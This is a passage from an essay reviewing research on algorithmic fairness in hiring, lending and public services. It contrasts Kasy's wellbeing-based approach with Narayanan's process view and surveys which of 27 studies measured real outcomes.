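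Kasy gives no figures, so the figures below are invented. All four earn $45,000, and Lakisha and Jamal each spend $10,000 a year on care. A promotion raises pay by $15,000, so the company promotes anyone it expects to bring in more than that.

| | Expected extra revenue if promoted, m(X) | Money left after care costs if not promoted, Y0 | Money left if promoted, Y1 | Result under the company's rule |
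|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | $25,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Greg | $21,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Lakisha | $13,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Jamal | $11,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 |

The company promoted the people who would bring in the most money, so a test based on profit finds no bias. Yet the gap between the white and Black employees has grown from $10,000 to $25,000.

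Suppose the company promoted Lakisha instead of Greg. The average gap between the two pairs would stay at $10,000, but Lakisha would have $15,000 more than Jamal, a difference that a comparison of racial averages would miss. Greg would lose $15,000, Lakisha would gain $15,000, and the company would make $8,000 less. If a dollar counts equally for Greg and the company's owners, the change is an improvement only if a dollar for Lakisha counts at least 1.53 times as much (23 ÷ 15). Many people would accept that weight because Lakisha has less money, and others would not, but under Kasy's method they have to state the weight openly.

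In a second, opposite example, a university admits some minority applicants with lower predicted grades to correct for past exclusion, and an auditor calls its algorithm biased. Kasy had made this point in a 2021 paper with the computer scientist Rediet Abebe, *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They argue that affirmative action can fail a fairness test while making people's wellbeing more equal, and that more accurate prediction can make treatment less equal and still pass.

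The equation leaves out displacement between applicants. Kasy assumes for simplicity that a decision about one person doesn't affect anyone else's wellbeing, but in a crowded labour market this assumption could hide much of the effect.

### Narayanan's category error

While Kasy wants researchers to measure a different outcome, Narayanan (2025) wants them to study the whole decision process, including the organisation, the staff who use the software and the people they judge. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* argues that fairness is a property of this process, and that it is a category error to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair.

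Narayanan cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where judges began using risk scores to decide which defendants to release before trial. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges' leniency increased more in mostly white rural counties than in racially mixed cities. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, so an audit of the score alone would have missed the cause of the disparity.

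Narayanan similarly points out that employers use software to score recorded interviews or games mostly when hiring for low-paid jobs, such as shop and call-centre work, and seldom when hiring the engineers and psychologists who build it. People on low incomes therefore bear most of the burden, even if each product treats women and men alike. Applying a definition of fairness to one system at a time can't reveal this. Narayanan calls fairness fixes to this software "a bandage for a bandage", since the software already covers up a hiring process that doesn't work well.

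Narayanan also suggests why fairness became the main concern. It gives computer scientists a tidy mathematical problem, lawyers new questions under familiar laws, and journalists a story that readers understand immediately. Companies found it less threatening than demands for deeper reform because they could often respond with technical adjustments. Narayanan presents these explanations as impressions from years of working in the field.

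Narayanan credits the fairness movement with some real changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women. He thinks such cases are few and that they needed public scrutiny or the threat of legal action.

### Why false claims still matter

Showing that a claim is false can be enough to get people their money back. Income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts, and nobody had to measure the victims' wellbeing to establish that. The government refunded the money after the Federal Court ruled the method unlawful.

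There is a good case for testing more claims about hiring tools. Vendors often advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knew of no vendor that had let independent researchers check whether its scores predict job performance. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting found that Retorio, a video-interview tool, gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. An employer that relies on such a score may turn away good workers for no reason, and an audit that compares men's and women's pass rates could miss the problem. Narayanan has called tools like this elaborate random number generators, but Avery and colleagues found that one tool's scores predicted applicants' later careers better than recruiters' scores did.

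Bias also matters in Kasy's approach, as one mechanism that makes people's wellbeing unequal. Kasy suspects bias isn't a central cause of racial inequality where firms predict well and maximise profit, but calls this an empirical question. Software could also widen gaps without error, for instance by learning that women and minorities are less able to move for work and offering them lower pay. Knowing the mechanism helps people choose a remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues could propose a better target for the hospital software because they traced the problem to its use of medical bills. A study that showed only worse health among Black patients would not have revealed that remedy.

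The hardest objection for Kasy to answer is that wellbeing is difficult to observe and to weigh between people. Researchers could measure legal rights, income and health, the options open to a person, or how people judge their own lives, and each choice could favour a different rule. They must also decide whose wellbeing counts. A court can check whether a ratio is below 0.8, but it would struggle to decide whether a dollar for Lakisha should count as much as $1.53 for Greg.

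Narayanan shares some of these worries. Goods such as freedom have no market price, and opponents of regulation have long used cost–benefit analysis because the costs of rules are easier to count than the benefits. But Narayanan also describes a survey whose rough estimate of wellbeing was enough to challenge the whole practice of detaining people before trial. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention before trial is justified only for someone extremely likely to commit a serious crime, and no existing risk tool can identify such people.

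In the LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, the law professor Frank Pasquale treats the two kinds of research as complementary. First-wave researchers try to improve existing systems, while second-wave researchers ask whether anyone should use them and who should control them. Pasquale expects some conflicts. For example, adding more minority faces to a database makes face recognition more accurate for minorities but also exposes more of them to surveillance.

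### How far 27 studies followed people

Zhao and Wei argue that each kind of evidence about recruitment software can support only certain claims. A good score on a test of résumé matching supports a claim about matching, but not one about employment. The table extends this idea beyond recruitment software, classifying each study by the furthest outcome it measured. It leaves out studies that measured only workers' output.

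| | Score, recommendation or simulated decision | Actual job, loan, benefit or other decision | Income, profit or wellbeing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Gao and colleagues; Vohra and Ravikiran; Bommasani and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Jabarian and Henkel; Aka and colleagues; Avery and colleagues; van Inwegen and colleagues | None |
| Credit | Bowen and colleagues; Fuster and colleagues; Albanesi and Vamossy; Chioda and colleagues | Bartlett, Morse and colleagues; Coots and colleagues; Howell and colleagues | Di Maggio and colleagues |
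| Health care and public services | Moon and colleagues; Aiken and colleagues | Obermeyer and colleagues; Wu and Meyer; Elzayn and colleagues | Grimon and Mills; *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* |
| AI at work | None | None | *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*; Humlum and Vestergaard; de Souza; Otis and colleagues |

Of the 27 studies, 17 measured an actual decision or something that happened after it, so the criticism that research only tests claims about systems is wrong about the research as a whole. The criticism is much stronger for software that judges people, because only three of the 23 studies in the first three rows measured how people fared afterwards. Grimon and Mills counted children's injuries, and the Togo trial tested the cash payments rather than the method for choosing recipients. The third study, by Di Maggio and colleagues, is the only one that reported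 later economic outcomes for people whom software had assessed, in this case a lender's.

The four studies in the bottom row did measure pay or profit, but they concern people who use AI or work in jobs it affects. These 27 studies are not a random sample, so the proportions could differ in other research.

### The people missing from the records

None of the hiring studies followed what rejected applicants went on to earn. One reason is that a fixed cut-off leaves few comparable applicants who were hired. If a company rejects everyone who scores below 70, researchers can't tell from its records how getting the job would have affected someone who scored 65. They can compare applicants who scored 69 and 71, but that reveals little about people further from the cut-off.

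A company could solve much of this problem by interviewing a random tenth of applicants who score between 60 and 70. Researchers would still need tax or payroll records to find out what everyone earned later. They would also need the applicants' consent or a legal right to link the data.

Researchers also know little about who gets the job when software rejects an applicant. The effect on inequality depends on whether the employer hires someone richer or poorer, or leaves the post empty. An employer could find this out from its own files if it recorded applicants' circumstances, but few employers have a reason to collect or share that information.

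People who never apply are even harder to study. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women usually apply to a company, which shortlists 10 percent of each group. The company then adds a recorded interview that deters 300 of the women and none of the men, and it still shortlists 10 percent of those who remain. It now shortlists 30 fewer women, but the ratio of selection rates is still 1. Neither the four-fifths test nor the audits required by New York's Local Law 144 would detect the change.

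How companies and the public split the gains is mostly hidden in contracts and accounts. To work it out for a hiring tool, a researcher would need the vendor's price, the employer's savings and any change in wages or in what customers pay. Reuel and colleagues found in interviews that AI developers give low priority to disclosing information such as costs unless it helps sell a product or the law requires it. Narayanan has seen few attempts to measure what human oversight and appeals cost. Without that figure, an agency can't tell whether software saves money after paying staff to deal with its mistakes.

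Poorer countries get less research attention than their populations would suggest, and measures that look encouraging there can mislead. In Kenya, mobile apps have lent money to many people whom banks did not serve, which would look like progress in a study of loan approvals. But Pasquale cites research by Kevin Donovan and Emma Park showing that lenders can charge as much as 100 percent a year on these small loans. Whether a loan helped depends on what the borrower did with the money, and few researchers follow borrowers long enough to find out.

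Limited access to software can't fully explain the shortage of studies in some regions. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) reviews 176 audits to examine geographical and linguistic disparities in research on online platforms. It concentrates on public platforms because researchers can audit them from anywhere.

### Why companies and governments produce so little evidence

Limited access is a serious obstacle to research on most hiring and lending software. Birhane and colleagues write that auditors without a contract struggle to get the information they need and risk retaliation from the companies they study. Auditors with a contract get better access, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Both arrangements make it easier to test a product from outside or check one agreed statistic than to follow thousands of applicants for ten years.

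Demographic records are often missing too. Dolata and colleagues note that methods for correcting bias need data on traits such as gender or ethnicity, which the law may forbid organisations to collect. The 2026 change to Regulation B also gives US lenders less reason to estimate borrowers' race. In hiring, records of income or family wealth are even rarer, so a study with complete data on race might still not show whether a tool favours people from richer families.

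Finally, organisations seldom introduce software in a way that lets anyone measure its effects. Indiana's rollout did so only by accident. Many governments introduce new systems region by region because they can't train all their staff at once. Choosing the order by lottery would add little cost and give researchers a fair comparison until the last region joined. But an agency that expects criticism may not want that comparison made.
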